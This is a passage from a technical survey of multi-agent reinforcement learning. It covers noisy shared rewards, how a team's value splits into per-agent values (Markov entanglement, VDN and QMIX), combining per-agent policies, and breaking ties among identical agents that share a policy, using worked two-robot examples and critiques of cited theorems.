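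Yang and Liu then compared two standard learning algorithms with their own method, which gives each agent an additional signal from an engineering model of how the system should ideally look. The task was to assign computing jobs to servers, and rewards were negative, with values closer to zero being better. With 2 agents, all the methods did about equally well. With 10 agents, their method reached −9.7, while the standard algorithms reached about −29, even after 2.5 times as much training. This result is consistent with growing noise, but it doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the engineering model also provides knowledge that the other algorithms lack.

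The variance of a gradient estimate can be misleading on its own. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives the example of a simple cooperative game with two actions per agent, where the probability that a single-sample estimate points in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents, although its variance falls too. Suppose that in a game of this kind the team earns 1 if all agents choose action 1 and nothing otherwise, and that each agent chooses action 1 with probability one half. The estimate from a single run is zero unless all agents choose action 1, which with ten agents happens on average once in 1,024 runs. The variance is therefore tiny, but the standard deviation is still about 32 times as large as the gradient.

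The same caution applies to teams that share an average reward. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) prove that a team's average reward approaches a constant as the team grows, and conclude that the reward then carries no information about what any agent did. The shrinking variance alone does not establish this, since multiplying the average by the team size $N$ would restore the sum and all its variation. But if the agents' rewards vary independently, an agent's own effect on the average shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, while the noise shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The ratio of effect to noise therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, as it does for the sum.

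Radke and colleagues also find that shared rewards can help agents learn actions that earn nothing themselves but allow others to earn. In one of their test environments, apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and only picking apples earns a reward. An agent that receives only its own rewards has little reason to learn to clean. In a team, a cleaner receives a share whenever a teammate picks an apple, and the chance that some teammate is picking rises with team size.

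The experiments show both effects. In a small environment with four states, a single agent earned 25 per cent of the best possible reward and a pair earned 67 per cent, while larger teams earned progressively smaller shares. In the apple environment, the average reward was highest for teams of two and four. The team of four divided the work, with two agents picking and two cleaning different parts of the river. In the team of six, three agents cleaned, and two of them cleaned the same stretch. These agents learned separately and saw only their own surroundings, so a team that exchanges states may not peak at the same size.

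An algorithm can also reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the shared reward. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline's expected value, given the situation, does not depend on the agent's action. In the valleys, the total return of the other 49 pairs is such a baseline, and subtracting it removes all the noise they cause. In a system with a router, a natural baseline is the expected reward without the agent, and subtracting it leaves the agent's contribution.

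In an experiment that trained small language models on school mathematics problems, nine models learned faster from the contribution signal than from the shared reward, and the contribution signal still worked at twice the learning rate. With three models, the experiment showed no difference between the signals.

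## When the team's value splits into one value per agent

The team return is the sum of the individual returns, but each individual return can depend on the whole team state. Planning would be much easier if the team's value were a sum of functions of one local state each:

$$
V(s_1, \ldots, s_N) = V_1(s_1) + \cdots + V_N(s_N).
$$

For ten agents with five local states each, a table of the team's value has 9,765,625 entries, while the ten tables of the agents' values have 50 in total. According to *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (Chen and Peng, 2025), the ride-hailing companies DiDi and Lyft add up values learned for individual drivers to approximate the value of the whole fleet, and use this to help dispatch cars.

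### Agents that do not affect one another

The split is exact when the agents are independent. Suppose each agent's reward and policy depend only on its own local state and action, and the transition kernel is a product with one factor per agent. Then the other agents do not affect agent $n$'s future, so its expected return depends only on its initial local state. The team's value is the sum of these expected returns.

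For example, suppose each robot receives a reward of 4 at Rich and 1 at Poor, however many robots are there. Each robot should go to Rich and stay. A robot's value is then 40 if it starts at Rich and $1 + 0.9 \times 40 = 37$ if it starts at Poor. The team's value is the sum of the two robots' values, which is 80 from (Rich, Rich), 77 from either split state and 74 from (Poor, Poor).

With two agents and two local states, there is a quick test for a split:

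$$
V(\text{Rich, Rich}) + V(\text{Poor, Poor}) = V(\text{Rich, Poor}) + V(\text{Poor, Rich}).
$$

If $V$ splits, both sides equal $V_1(\text{Rich}) + V_1(\text{Poor}) + V_2(\text{Rich}) + V_2(\text{Poor})$. Here both sides are 154.

### Robots that share a site's earnings

In the original example, where robots at the same site share its earnings, the optimal values fail the test because $49 + 46 = 95$ and $50 + 50 = 100$, so no choice of local functions reproduces them. The closest sum gives each robot 25.125 at Rich and 23.625 at Poor. The team's value is then 50.25 instead of 49 with both robots at Rich, 48.75 instead of 50 with one at each site, and 47.25 instead of 46 with both at Poor, an error of 1.25 in each case.

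That error is small, but it changes the decision. The sum is highest when both robots are at Rich, so a controller that planned with the sum would send both there and keep them there. From (Rich, Rich), it would earn 40 over the run instead of 49.

The robots' individual returns show where the split fails. The table uses the optimal joint policy in which robot 1 always goes to Rich and robot 2 to Poor.

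| Starting state | Robot 1's return | Robot 2's return | Team return |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Rich, Rich) | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| (Rich, Poor) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| (Poor, Rich) | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| (Poor, Poor) | 36.5 | 9.5 | 46 |

Robot 1's return from Rich is 40 if it starts there alone and 38 if the other robot starts there too. Under this policy, neither robot reacts to the other or affects the other's movements. The difference comes entirely from the shared earnings in the first step, so independent movement is not enough for the team's value to split into one value per agent.

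### Markov entanglement

Chen and Peng leave shared earnings aside and ask how much the agents' movements and choices may depend on one another. In their main model, each agent's reward depends only on its own local state and action. They fix a joint policy and collect in a matrix $P_{AB}$ the probabilities of going from one combination of both agents' states and actions to the next. Two agents A and B are separable if

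$$
P_{AB} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} x_j\, P_A^{(j)} \otimes P_B^{(j)}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{K} x_j = 1.
$$

Each $P_A^{(j)}$ and $P_B^{(j)}$ is a transition matrix for one agent, and $\otimes$ combines them by multiplying their probabilities, as if the agents moved independently. If no such formula exists, the agents are entangled. Chen and Peng borrowed the name and the form of the definition from quantum physics.

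When the weights $x_j$ are positive, the formula describes a process that picks one of several independent systems at random at every step. In Chen and Peng's example, a fair coin decides which of two agents acts while the other stays idle, so the agents are separable even though their actions are perfectly correlated.

Suppose that such a coin picks one robot to move at every step, and that each robot again receives its site's full reward. Each robot is then equally likely to be at either site from the next step on, and receives an average reward of 2.5 per step. A robot's value is $4 + 9 \times 2.5 = 26.5$ from Rich and 23.5 from Poor. The team's value is 53 with both robots at Rich, 50 with one at each site and 47 with both at Poor. In each case this is the sum of the robots' individual values. The correlation between the robots' moves does not matter, because the expected value of a sum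 depends only on each robot's own probabilities.

The general proof uses the same fact. If a function depends only on agent A's state and action, as A's reward does, then so does its expected value one step ahead, because B's probabilities add up to 1 in each term of the formula and drop out. Repeating this for every future step shows that A's expected return depends only on A's starting state and action. Chen and Peng prove this for the action values $Q$. For a split of $V$, they also require the rewards to depend only on the state.

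Conversely, if the $Q$-values split for every choice of local rewards, the agents must be separable. The proof describes the matrices that are not separable, which gives a simple test. Two agents are separable exactly when the probabilities of A's next state and action do not depend on B's current state and action, and vice versa. If B does influence A, one can reward A for an outcome that B makes more likely, and A's value then depends on B. The values of entangled agents may still split for particular rewards, for example when every reward is zero.

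This test also shows why the weights may be negative, which the quantum definition forbids. Suppose each robot's next site is always Rich or Poor with probability one half. The two robots end up at the same site unless both are now at Rich, when they end up at different sites. Neither robot's own probabilities depend on the other robot, so the transition probabilities are separable. But no mixture of independent systems with nonnegative weights can produce them. If each robot followed a fixed rule based on its own site, and the rules agreed in the three "same site" cases, they would also agree when both robots are at Rich.

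### How large the error can be

Most agents are entangled to some degree, so Chen and Peng measure the distance from $P_{AB}$ to the nearest separable matrix. For agent A alone, this distance is $E_A$, the error of the best model of A that ignores B. The error is the largest gap between the model's probability and the true one, over all events and situations. It is 0 if B has no influence on A.

Each agent learns its local values $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ from its own record of states, actions and rewards, as though it were alone. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the largest possible rewards, then in every situation

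$$
\big| Q_{AB} - (Q_A + Q_B) \big| \;\le\; \frac{4\gamma\,(E_A r_A + E_B r_B)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.
$$

The bound is zero for separable agents, but it can be very loose. For robots that receive the full reward, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the right side is $1{,}440 \times (E_A + E_B)$. The team return is always between 20 and 80, so the bound is useful only if the two errors add up to less than about 0.04. If robot 1 moves whenever robot 2 is with it, the best model that ignores robot 2 gives robot 1 a 0.5 chance of moving. $E_A$ is then 0.5 and the bound is at least 720.

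The bound is more useful for large restless bandits, which are teams of $N$ identical agents that each follow their own transition rule, but a planner can activate only $M$ of them at each step. For example, a health service may be able to call only some of its patients each day. An index policy ranks the local states by priority and activates agents in that order, breaking ties at random. Whether a patient gets a call therefore depends on the states of all the others.

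Chen and Peng prove that each agent's entanglement under an index policy is at most $C/\sqrt{N}$, where $C$ does not depend on $N$. In a large team the proportion of agents in each local state hardly varies, so an agent's own state nearly determines whether the planner activates it. The error bound for the whole team grows with $\sqrt{N}$ while the team's value normally grows with $N$, so in a team 100 times as large the bound on the error per agent is a tenth as large. This error is an average over the situations the team encounters in the long run. The proof assumes that the proportions converge to the same point however the team starts, and that at this point the planner activates some but not all of the agents in one local state.

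Chen and Peng checked these rates by simulation on a standard problem with four local states and up to 1,800 agents. The largest team has more than $10^{1000}$ team states, but they learned the local values from runs of only $5N$ steps. As predicted, the estimated entanglement fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and the error grew in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. The simulation tested the kind of problem the theorem covers, so it gives little evidence about teams whose agents affect one another's movements or rewards.

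Practitioners can estimate entanglement from simulated runs before they rely on a sum of local values. Low entanglement guarantees a small error if the rewards are local, but the error can also be small when entanglement is high. The estimate applies only to the policy that produced the runs, so an improved policy needs a new one.

### Value factorisation in learning

Many learning algorithms use a looser split, learning one function $Q_i$ per agent and combining these into an estimate $Q_{\text{tot}}$ of the team's action value. The $Q_i$ need not equal any agent's expected return. They are meant to let each agent choose its action alone, which works if the actions that maximise the separate $Q_i$ together maximise $Q_{\text{tot}}$. Researchers call this condition individual-global-max, or IGM.

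Value-Decomposition Networks (VDN, 2018) adds the individual functions. QMIX, from the same year, replaces the sum with a neural network that may also use the full state but is constrained so that $Q_{\text{tot}}$ never falls when some $Q_i$ rises. Both designs guarantee IGM. QMIX can represent everything VDN can and more, but it cannot represent a task in which an agent's better action depends on what another agent does.

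The two robots are in that position at (Rich, Rich), where the action values are 48.1 if both stay, 49 if exactly one moves and 45.4 if both move. Robot 1 should move if robot 2 stays, and stay if robot 2 moves. Under the monotonic restriction, one of robot 1's actions must be at least as good as the other in both cases. QMIX could still learn an optimal policy by favouring one of the two good plans, say the one where only robot 1 moves. But it would then have to value the plan where only robot 2 moves no higher than both robots moving, so it could not learn the correct values of 49 and 45.4 for these two cases.

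Later methods relaxed the restriction with more elaborate networks, and Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed it altogether in *Beyond Monotonicity*. Without it, the combining network can fit the team's values perfectly even when the agents' individual functions favour the wrong actions. Hu and colleagues argue that agents solve this problem by mostly taking the action that currently looks best, which makes those wrong fits unstable, so that learning moves away from them. If agents instead try all actions equally often, nothing steers learning towards the right individual functions.

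The proof covers games with a single state and one best joint action, but the instability theorem cannot be right as stated. Its loss function is a weighted average of squared errors, so it is never negative. The loss is zero at a perfect fit and cannot fall further, but the theorem requires a direction in which it does. Learning would stop at such a point because every update is proportional to an error and all the errors are zero. The case for removing the restriction therefore rests on the experiments.

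Two of these are one-step games for two agents with three actions, A, B and C. In the first, the team earns 12 if both choose A, loses 12 if only one does, and otherwise earns 0. QMIX valued the best pair at −12 and earned 0. The unrestricted version learned the whole payoff table, and both agents chose A. In the second game, the team earns 12 if both choose A, 10 if either chooses C, and otherwise 0. QMIX chose C and earned 10, while the unrestricted version again earned 12.

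Hu and colleagues also report that their method scored higher than QMIX and two later methods on three difficult StarCraft maps and three football tasks, with five runs each. Besides changing the restriction, they added a reward for visiting unfamiliar states and trained on the value of the actions the agents actually took next instead of the maximum value, which is unreliable when IGM may fail. The comparison with QMIX therefore does not isolate the effect of the restriction. On the football tasks, scores rose slowly and then sharply. They attribute this to an escape from unstable solutions, but that explanation lacks support given the problem with the theorem.

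### Combining policies trained with different teammates

Reusing individual values raises a further difficulty, because each value depends on how the agent's teammates behave and can become wrong when the teammates change. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (Zhao and Li, 2026) studies this problem for teams whose objective changes after training, such as traffic signals that should favour throughput at rush hour and short queues at night.

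A single agent can handle a change of objective well by reusing a library of policies. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable quantities, and the agent stores the expected discounted total of each quantity under every policy in the library. Multiplying a policy's totals by the new weights and adding the results gives its value for the new objective. For instance, a policy with totals of 15 and 19 has value $9 \times 15 + 8 \times 19 = 287$ under weights 9 and 8. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any policy in the library. The resulting policy is never worse than the best one in the library.

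Zhao and Li prove that the guarantee fails when every agent in a team applies this rule to its own stored values, an approach several research groups have used. In their counterexample, two agents act twice. Each is rewarded for its own action, but the rewards in the second step depend on whether the agents took the same action in the first.

| Step | Agent 1, action 0 | Agent 1, action 1 | Agent 2, action 0 | Agent 2, action 1 |
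|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second, after equal actions | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Second, after different actions | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

In the best joint policy in the library, agent 1 takes action 0 and agent 2 takes action 1 at first, and then both take action 0. This policy earns $33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287$, and the other earns 213.

Based on its stored values, agent 1 prefers action 0, which is worth $33 + 101 = 134$ if agent 2 takes action 1 as before. Agent 2 also prefers action 0, which is worth $56 + 119 = 175$ if agent 1 takes action 0. Both therefore take action 0, so they receive the payments that follow equal actions. Agent 1 gets only $33 + 60 = 93$, and the team gets 268, less than the 287 it could have had by following the library. The best possible total is 321.

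The two-site robots, with shared earnings, can fail in the same way even though neither affects the other's movements. Suppose the library contains both the policy that sends robot 1 to Rich and robot 2 to Poor, and the reverse. Each robot's own values are higher under the policy that sends it to Rich, so both go there and stay, like the mismatched pair described earlier.

Zhao and Li give two conditions that together restore the guarantee. Agents choosing separately must reach the best joint action, as in IGM, and the stored values must remain correct for the new combination of policies. The second condition holds if each agent's movements and rewards depend only on its own state and action, which is again the case of independent agents.

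A team can also avoid the problem by switching together. In every state, all agents follow whichever complete joint policy in the library has the highest team value there. The team never does worse this way than with any single policy in the library, because each value describes the teammates the agents actually have. But the team can only use joint policies that it has already trained, so it may do poorly on an objective that gives different agents different goals.

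Zhao and Li's own method trains each agent's values for many possible objectives of its teammates. A second network uses the joint state to pick a policy for each agent from the resulting library. They tested the method with two agents on a 5 × 5 grid, where agents that aim for the same cell collide with a set probability. The table shows the average team return on the task in which the agents compete for the same region.

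| Collision probability | Team switches together | Each agent chooses alone | Zhao and Li's method | Retrained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 37.6 |
| 0.25 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 31.5 | 30.6 |
| 0.5 | 31.3 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| 1 | 31.2 | 7.1 | 31.2 | 30.3 |

Separate choices do best when collisions are impossible and far worse when collisions are certain. Outdated values are only part of the reason. The stored quantities also leave out the penalty for collisions, so the agents could not have foreseen it even with correct totals. Zhao and Li's method stays close to the better of the two simple rules throughout but rarely beats it in this task. Its advantage is that the team does not need to know in advance which rule will work.

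## One policy for identical agents, and how ties are broken

A team in which every agent has its own policy has $N$ policies to learn. Khan and colleagues consider this intractable when $N$ is large, so they require all agents to execute the same one:

$$
\max_{\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_N} L(\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_N) \quad \text{subject to } \pi_n = \pi_m \text{ for all } n, m.
$$

They assume that the policies of agents in one population have similar network parameters, so a single policy can approximate them all. The agents can then behave differently only because they see different things, as in a swarm.

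### Each agent needs its own view

Taken literally, this constraint is too strict. In Khan and colleagues' notation, a policy maps the ordered list of all local states to an action, and after the exchange of states every agent holds the same list. Agents that share a policy would therefore always take the same action. In the navigation test, they would all change velocity in the same way at every step, so the group would move in formation and never spread out over its goals.

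Each agent therefore needs a view of the team state that shows which entry is its own. Agents have such a view in Khan and colleagues' navigation test, where each one observes the goals and the other agents relative to its own position. The agents then share a function of the view, $a_{nt} = \pi(o_n(s_t))$, where $o_n$ turns the team state into agent $n$'s view. For the two robots, each robot's view lists its own site and then its partner's.

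Sharing one policy greatly reduces the number of policies to search. With $N$ robots at the two sites, a robot's view can consist of its own site and the number of other robots at Rich, so there are $2N$ possible views. Three robots have 6 views and therefore $2^6 = 64$ deterministic shared policies, compared with almost 17 million joint policies. Ten robots have about a million shared policies, while the number of their joint policies has more than 3,000 digits. This reduction could easily exclude the best joint policy.

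### When sharing loses nothing

Chen, Li and Zhang, in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, set out to prove that this never happens in a homogeneous Markov game, where transitions, rewards and views all respect relabelling. Their theorem equates the best team return over all joint policies with the best over shared ones:

$$
\max_{\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_N} J(\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_N) \;=\; \max_{\pi} J(\pi,\ldots,\pi).
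$$

Each agent on the left has its own policy and sees the whole team state, while the agents on the right all apply the same policy, each to its own view.

The proof begins with the views. By definition each view is a one-to-one function of the team state, so an agent can work out the state from its view and loses nothing by acting on the view. Next, take any team state $s$ and let $M$ swap agents $i$ and $j$. Since the transitions and rewards do not depend on names, Chen, Li and Zhang infer that some optimal joint policy has agent $j$ do in $Ms$ what agent $i$ does in $s$:

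$$
\pi^*_i(\cdot \mid s) = \pi^*_j(\cdot \mid Ms).
$$

Swapping agents $i$ and $j$ also swaps their views, so agent $i$'s view in $s$ is the same as agent $j$'s view in $Ms$. The two agents therefore respond in the same way to the same view. This holds for every pair of agents and every state, so one policy describes them all.

In the two-site example, robot 1 in (Rich, Poor) and robot 2 in (Poor, Rich) have the same view. The policy "stay when the other robot is elsewhere" is optimal in both states, and both robots can follow it.

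A more concrete argument gives the same conclusion for any number of agents. Suppose the local states have a fixed order, say Rich before Poor, and a table gives a best joint action for each sorted list of local states. Each agent sorts the current list, looks up the joint action, and takes the entry at its own place. If a state and its best joint action are reordered in the same way, the result is still a best joint action for the reordered state, so the team acts optimally, and every agent uses the same table. This works only if each agent can find its own place in the sorted list, which is impossible if another agent has the same local state.

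### Tied states

In a tied state, two agents have the same local state. Swapping them changes nothing, so $Ms = s$, and the equation in the proof becomes

$$
\pi^*_i(\cdot \mid s) = \pi^*_j(\cdot \mid s).
$$

The two agents must then choose each action with the same probability. Symmetry guarantees only that swapping the agents' parts in one optimal plan gives another optimal plan, so there may be no optimal policy of this kind. For example, if the best plan has one agent leave and the other stay, swapping their parts gives a plan that still treats them differently.

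A game with a single state refutes the theorem as stated. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each earns 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Both agents are always in the same local state, so there is only one team state.

This game meets all three conditions for a homogeneous Markov game. The agents have the same actions and the same set of local states. Swapping them changes neither the transitions nor the rewards, because both agents always earn the same reward. Each agent observes the single state, so its observation is a one-to-one function of the team state and stays the same when the agents swap.

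If agent 1 always chooses 0 and agent 2 always chooses 1, each earns 1. If they share a policy that chooses 1 with probability $p$, their choices differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/2, so each earns at most 1/2 on average. The theorem would imply that these two maximum rewards, 1 and 1/2, are equal.

The averaged policy described earlier treats the agents alike and still earns 1. It picks (0, 1) half the time and (1, 0) the other half. But the agents need a shared coin flip to follow it, and the theorem is about agents that randomise separately.

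Sharing a policy therefore doesn't hurt the team's performance when ties never occur, or when tied agents should do the same thing. Chen, Li and Zhang illustrate their proof with three agents, one on the left, one in the middle and one on the right, so there are no ties. In the navigation task, too, two agents almost never have exactly the same position and velocity. Near-ties can still cause problems, because a policy that varies smoothly with the view gives almost the same action probabilities to two agents that are almost in the same place.

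### How much sharing can lose

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that the loss can grow exponentially with the size of the team. In their game, an even number $N$ of agents each choose 0 or 1 once. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse. Every other joint action earns nothing. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time. If all agents choose 1 with probability $p$, the expected reward is

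$$
2\,p^{N/2}(1-p)^{N/2},
$$

which is largest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $2/2^N = 1/2^{N-1}$. Ten agents that share a policy earn 1/512 of the optimum.

Chen, Li and Zhang repeat the figure of $1/2^{N-1}$ but list only one rewarded joint action, in which the first half of the agents play zero and the second half play one. With only that action rewarded, the best result under a shared policy is $1/2^N$. They also argue that the game falls outside their theorem because the agents act on the raw state, so swapping the agents does not swap their views. This is wrong for two agents when the reverse joint action is also rewarded, because the game is then the counterexample above, which meets every condition of the definition.

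With four or more agents, the game does fall outside the definition, because its rewards depend on which agents belong to which half. The choices (0, 0, 1, 1) earn 1, but exchanging agents 2 and 3 gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which earns nothing. Two similar games with interchangeable agents show how much ties alone can reduce the team's reward. In one, the team earns 1 whenever exactly half of the agents choose 1, whichever half it is. In the other, there are $N$ actions and the team earns 1 if all agents choose different ones. The table gives the best result of a shared policy when the optimum is 1.

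| Agents | Kuba and colleagues' game | Any even split earns 1 | All different actions earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.246 | 0.0004 |

Identical agents can lose almost all of the achievable team reward when each must take a different role. They lose far less when only the number of agents in each role matters, and less still when small errors in those numbers reduce the reward only slightly, as is common in large teams.

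### The tie at Rich

The two-site robots are tied in (Rich, Rich) and (Poor, Poor). In (Rich, Rich), the best joint plan sends one robot away and has a return of 49. Under a deterministic shared policy, either both robots stay or both leave. If both always stay, the team earns 4 at every step, for a return of 40. If they keep leaving and coming back together, the return is 25.8. The best deterministic shared policy therefore has a return of 40.

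Private randomness does much better, because the robots can try again at every step until they separate. Once they are at different sites they can see which robot is where, so both stay and the team's value is 50. Let $x$ be its value when both robots are at Rich and $y$ its value when both are at Poor. Moves are free, so only the robots' next positions matter, and the best probability $p$ of being at Poor in the next step is the same from either tied state. The expected value of the next state is

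$$
W = 2p(1-p) \times 50 + (1-p)^2\, x + p^2\, y,
$$

with $x = 4 + 0.9\,W$ and $y = 1 + 0.9\,W$. Setting the derivative of $W$ with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$
p = \frac{50 - x}{(50 - x) + (50 - y)}.
$$

The solution is $x \approx 47.4$, $y \approx 44.4$ and $p \approx 0.32$. Each robot should leave Rich with probability 0.32 and leave Poor with probability 0.68. Ending up together at Poor is worse than ending up together at Rich, so each robot favours Rich. The robots separate with probability 0.43 at each attempt, so they need 2.3 attempts on average.

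The tie lowers the team's value by only 1.6 from the joint optimum of 49. In the one-time decision discussed earlier, where each robot left with probability 0.2, the team averaged 41.8 because it could not retry after a failed attempt.

### What a local optimum guarantees

Once the robots have settled on a shared policy like this one, none of them can raise the team's return by acting differently alone. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove this in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, for games in which all players receive the same payoff and some players are interchangeable. They show that if a shared strategy is locally optimal, meaning that no small change made by all the interchangeable players together raises the payoff, then no player can raise it by changing alone, however large the change. With one common payoff, this is the person-by-person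 optimality described earlier.

The one-time decision at Rich illustrates the proof. If both robots leave with the same probability $p$, the team's expected return is $40 + 18p - 45p^2$, whose derivative is $18 - 90p$. If only one robot changes its probability, the derivative is half that, $9 - 45p$, as calculated earlier. Both derivatives are zero at $p = 0.2$. The return is also linear in each robot's own probability, so if a small change by one robot does not help, a large one does not either.

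Suppose $N$ interchangeable players share a strategy, and one of them could gain by switching to some action. If every player moves a small probability $\varepsilon$ to that action, the chance that exactly one player's choice changes is about $N\varepsilon$, while the chance that two or more change is of order $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the gain from single changes outweighs any harm from simultaneous ones, so the group improves and the shared strategy was not locally optimal.

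Players can face a symmetric choice of plans even if their circumstances differ. Emmons and colleagues' example is a fleet of taxis that differ in type and location. The choice is symmetric if each taxi is equally likely to end up in any of these roles and its programmers have to write its plan before they know which. The choice is not symmetric for robots that always start in (Rich, Poor), because robot 1 always has the better start.

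The theorem guarantees less than its title may suggest, because an equilibrium can earn the team less than the maximum. In one of the paper's examples, two taxis each choose to serve a group going home or a group going to work. The team earns 2 if they choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. The best shared strategy is for each taxi to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. If only one taxi changes its strategy, the team still averages 1.5, so the coin tosses are an equilibrium.

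A local optimum may not even be the best shared strategy. In the earlier game with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, always choosing $b$ is locally optimal but earns only half as much as always choosing $a$.

The result also means that once a team trained with one policy reaches a shared local optimum, training a single agent further while the others stay fixed cannot raise the team's return. At least two agents have to change to raise it.

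Two agents can often improve the team's return by changing their policies slightly in opposite directions. In the one-time decision, the expected return rises from 41.8 to 42.25 if robot 1 leaves with probability 0.3 and robot 2 with probability 0.1. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in all but some degenerate games, a shared local optimum is stable under such small joint changes exactly when it is deterministic. A tie that the team breaks by private randomness is therefore unstable. If one robot becomes slightly more likely to leave, the other does better by always staying.

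Emmons and colleagues tested how often the best shared strategy involves randomness. They generated 100 games for each combination of 2 to 5 players and 2 to 5 actions, and searched each game 20 times for the best shared strategy. When the payoffs were random, the best strategy they found involved randomness in 36 to 60 per cent of games, depending on the size. When the payoffs were highest for choosing the same action, it never did. These are one-step games with arbitrary payoffs, so the percentages are weak evidence about robots that have different positions and act over many steps.

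Sometimes a shared policy should not try to split the roles. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that earn 1 if all choose $a$, slightly more if exactly one chooses $b$ while the others choose $c$, and nothing otherwise. If each robot independently chooses $b$ with probability one tenth, the best value for splitting the roles, and $c$ otherwise, exactly one chooses $b$ only 39 per cent of the time. The best shared policy is therefore for all to choose $a$, which earns almost as much as a perfect split.

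The theorem also covers only players who draw a complete plan before the game begins. An agent in a Markov team usually randomises afresh at every step, which is not always equivalent, and the paper leaves such policies to future work. Emmons (2022) also states the theorem for games with several steps, in slides for a talk with the same title. The conclusion does hold in the two-site example. When one robot is at Poor next with probability 0.317, the expected value of the next state is 48.2 whichever site the other robot chooses.

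### Three ways to break a tie

The simplest way to do better than private randomness is to number the agents and include the number in each agent's view. A single function can then represent $N$ different policies, because its output can depend on the number in any way. With the rule "robot 1 leaves", the tied robots at Rich achieve the full 49. In the model, the number becomes part of the local state, so no two agents have the same local state. Khan and colleagues do this in their Survival test, where each agent's observation includes its ID.

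Numbering the agents loses some of the benefit of sharing a policy. Experience gathered as agent 1 may not help the network learn the role of agent 2, and if a team grows from ten agents to twelve, two of its numbers will not have occurred in training. Someone also has to assign the numbers.

Another way to break the tie is for the agents to act in turn. If the first robot announces its action, the second can do the opposite, and both can follow the same rule, such as "leave unless someone has already left". This takes one round of messages per agent in every step, but the agents in a collaborative Markov team exchange only their states. The team must also agree on who goes first. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) point out in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* that when nothing distinguishes the agents, choosing an order is the original problem again.

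Their own solution is for each agent to draw a random number and broadcast it. In a collaborative Markov team, the agents could send the number along with their local state. Two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 are equal with probability zero, so the rule "of two tied robots, the one with the lower number leaves" works with probability one and has a value of 49. By drawing numbers privately and then sharing them, the agents produce the common coin that the averaged policy needs.

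Real messages have a limited length, and Patil and colleagues calculate what that implies. Suppose that $N$ identical agents must choose $N$ different actions, and each draws and broadcasts $k$ random bits. They can assign the actions by rank if all the bit strings are different, which has probability

$$
\prod_{i=0}^{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{i}{2^k}\right).
$$

Ten agents succeed 96 per cent of the time with 10 bits each, and more than 99.99 per cent with 20. The proof counts any repeated string as a failure, which slightly overestimates the failure rate if agents also randomise privately. Two agents that share no bits choose different actions half of the time.

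The table compares the options for two tied agents.

| Shared policy | Chance of different actions in one attempt | Team's value from (Rich, Rich) | What the agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, same view | 0 | 40 | Nothing more |
| Private randomness | At most 1/2 | 47.4 | Nothing more |
| Numbered agents | 1 | 49 | An agreed numbering |
| Acting in turn | 1 | 49 | An agreed order and one message round per agent |
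| Shared random numbers | 1 | 49 | One message round and an agreed way to read the numbers |

Patil and colleagues built the random numbers into a neural network. Each agent draws a new number at every step, and its network ignores the information about any teammate with a lower number. The agent with the highest number therefore acts as if it were alone, while the agent with the lowest takes all its teammates into account.

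They tested this on the game in which all agents must choose different actions, known as the XOR game when there are two agents. The next table shows how often the team succeeded. "Top action" means each agent took its most probable action, and "sampled" means it drew an action from its probabilities.

| Method | 2 agents, 2 actions: top action / sampled | 3 agents, 3 actions: top action / sampled | Trained with 2 agents, tested with 3 (3 actions): top action / sampled |
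|---|---|---|---|
| Six other shared-policy methods | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.22 |
| Acting in turn, fixed order | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0.44 |
| Random numbers with ranking | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Same network without ranking | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.22 |

The six other methods reached exactly the limit for private randomness, which is 1/2 for two agents and 2/9 for three. Replacing the ranking with random noise inside the network did not help either. The agents have to see one another's numbers and use them in the same way.

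As the last column shows, agents that had learned to coordinate in pairs never succeeded as a group of three, so they did worse than agents choosing at random. Training also failed in larger games. With five agents and five actions, random choices succeed only 3.8 per cent of the time, so the agents rarely receive a reward to learn from, and training did not converge even when Patil and colleagues added intermediate rewards. A way to break ties exists for any number of agents, but training does not always produce it.

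Results in richer environments were mixed. In a task where agents collect food that reappears at random places, the network did about equally well with and without the ranking, because the agents' positions already distinguished them. In a simplified version of StarCraft, Patil and colleagues trained the network on battles with five units and tested it, without further training, on battles with eight. It won 49.7 per cent of the larger battles with the ranking and none without it, but in the smaller battles it won 83 per cent with the ranking and all of them without it. Exact ties are rare in these battles because units differ in type, position and health, so the gain in the larger battles probably came more from adapting to a new team than from breaking ties.

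### Teams that learned separately

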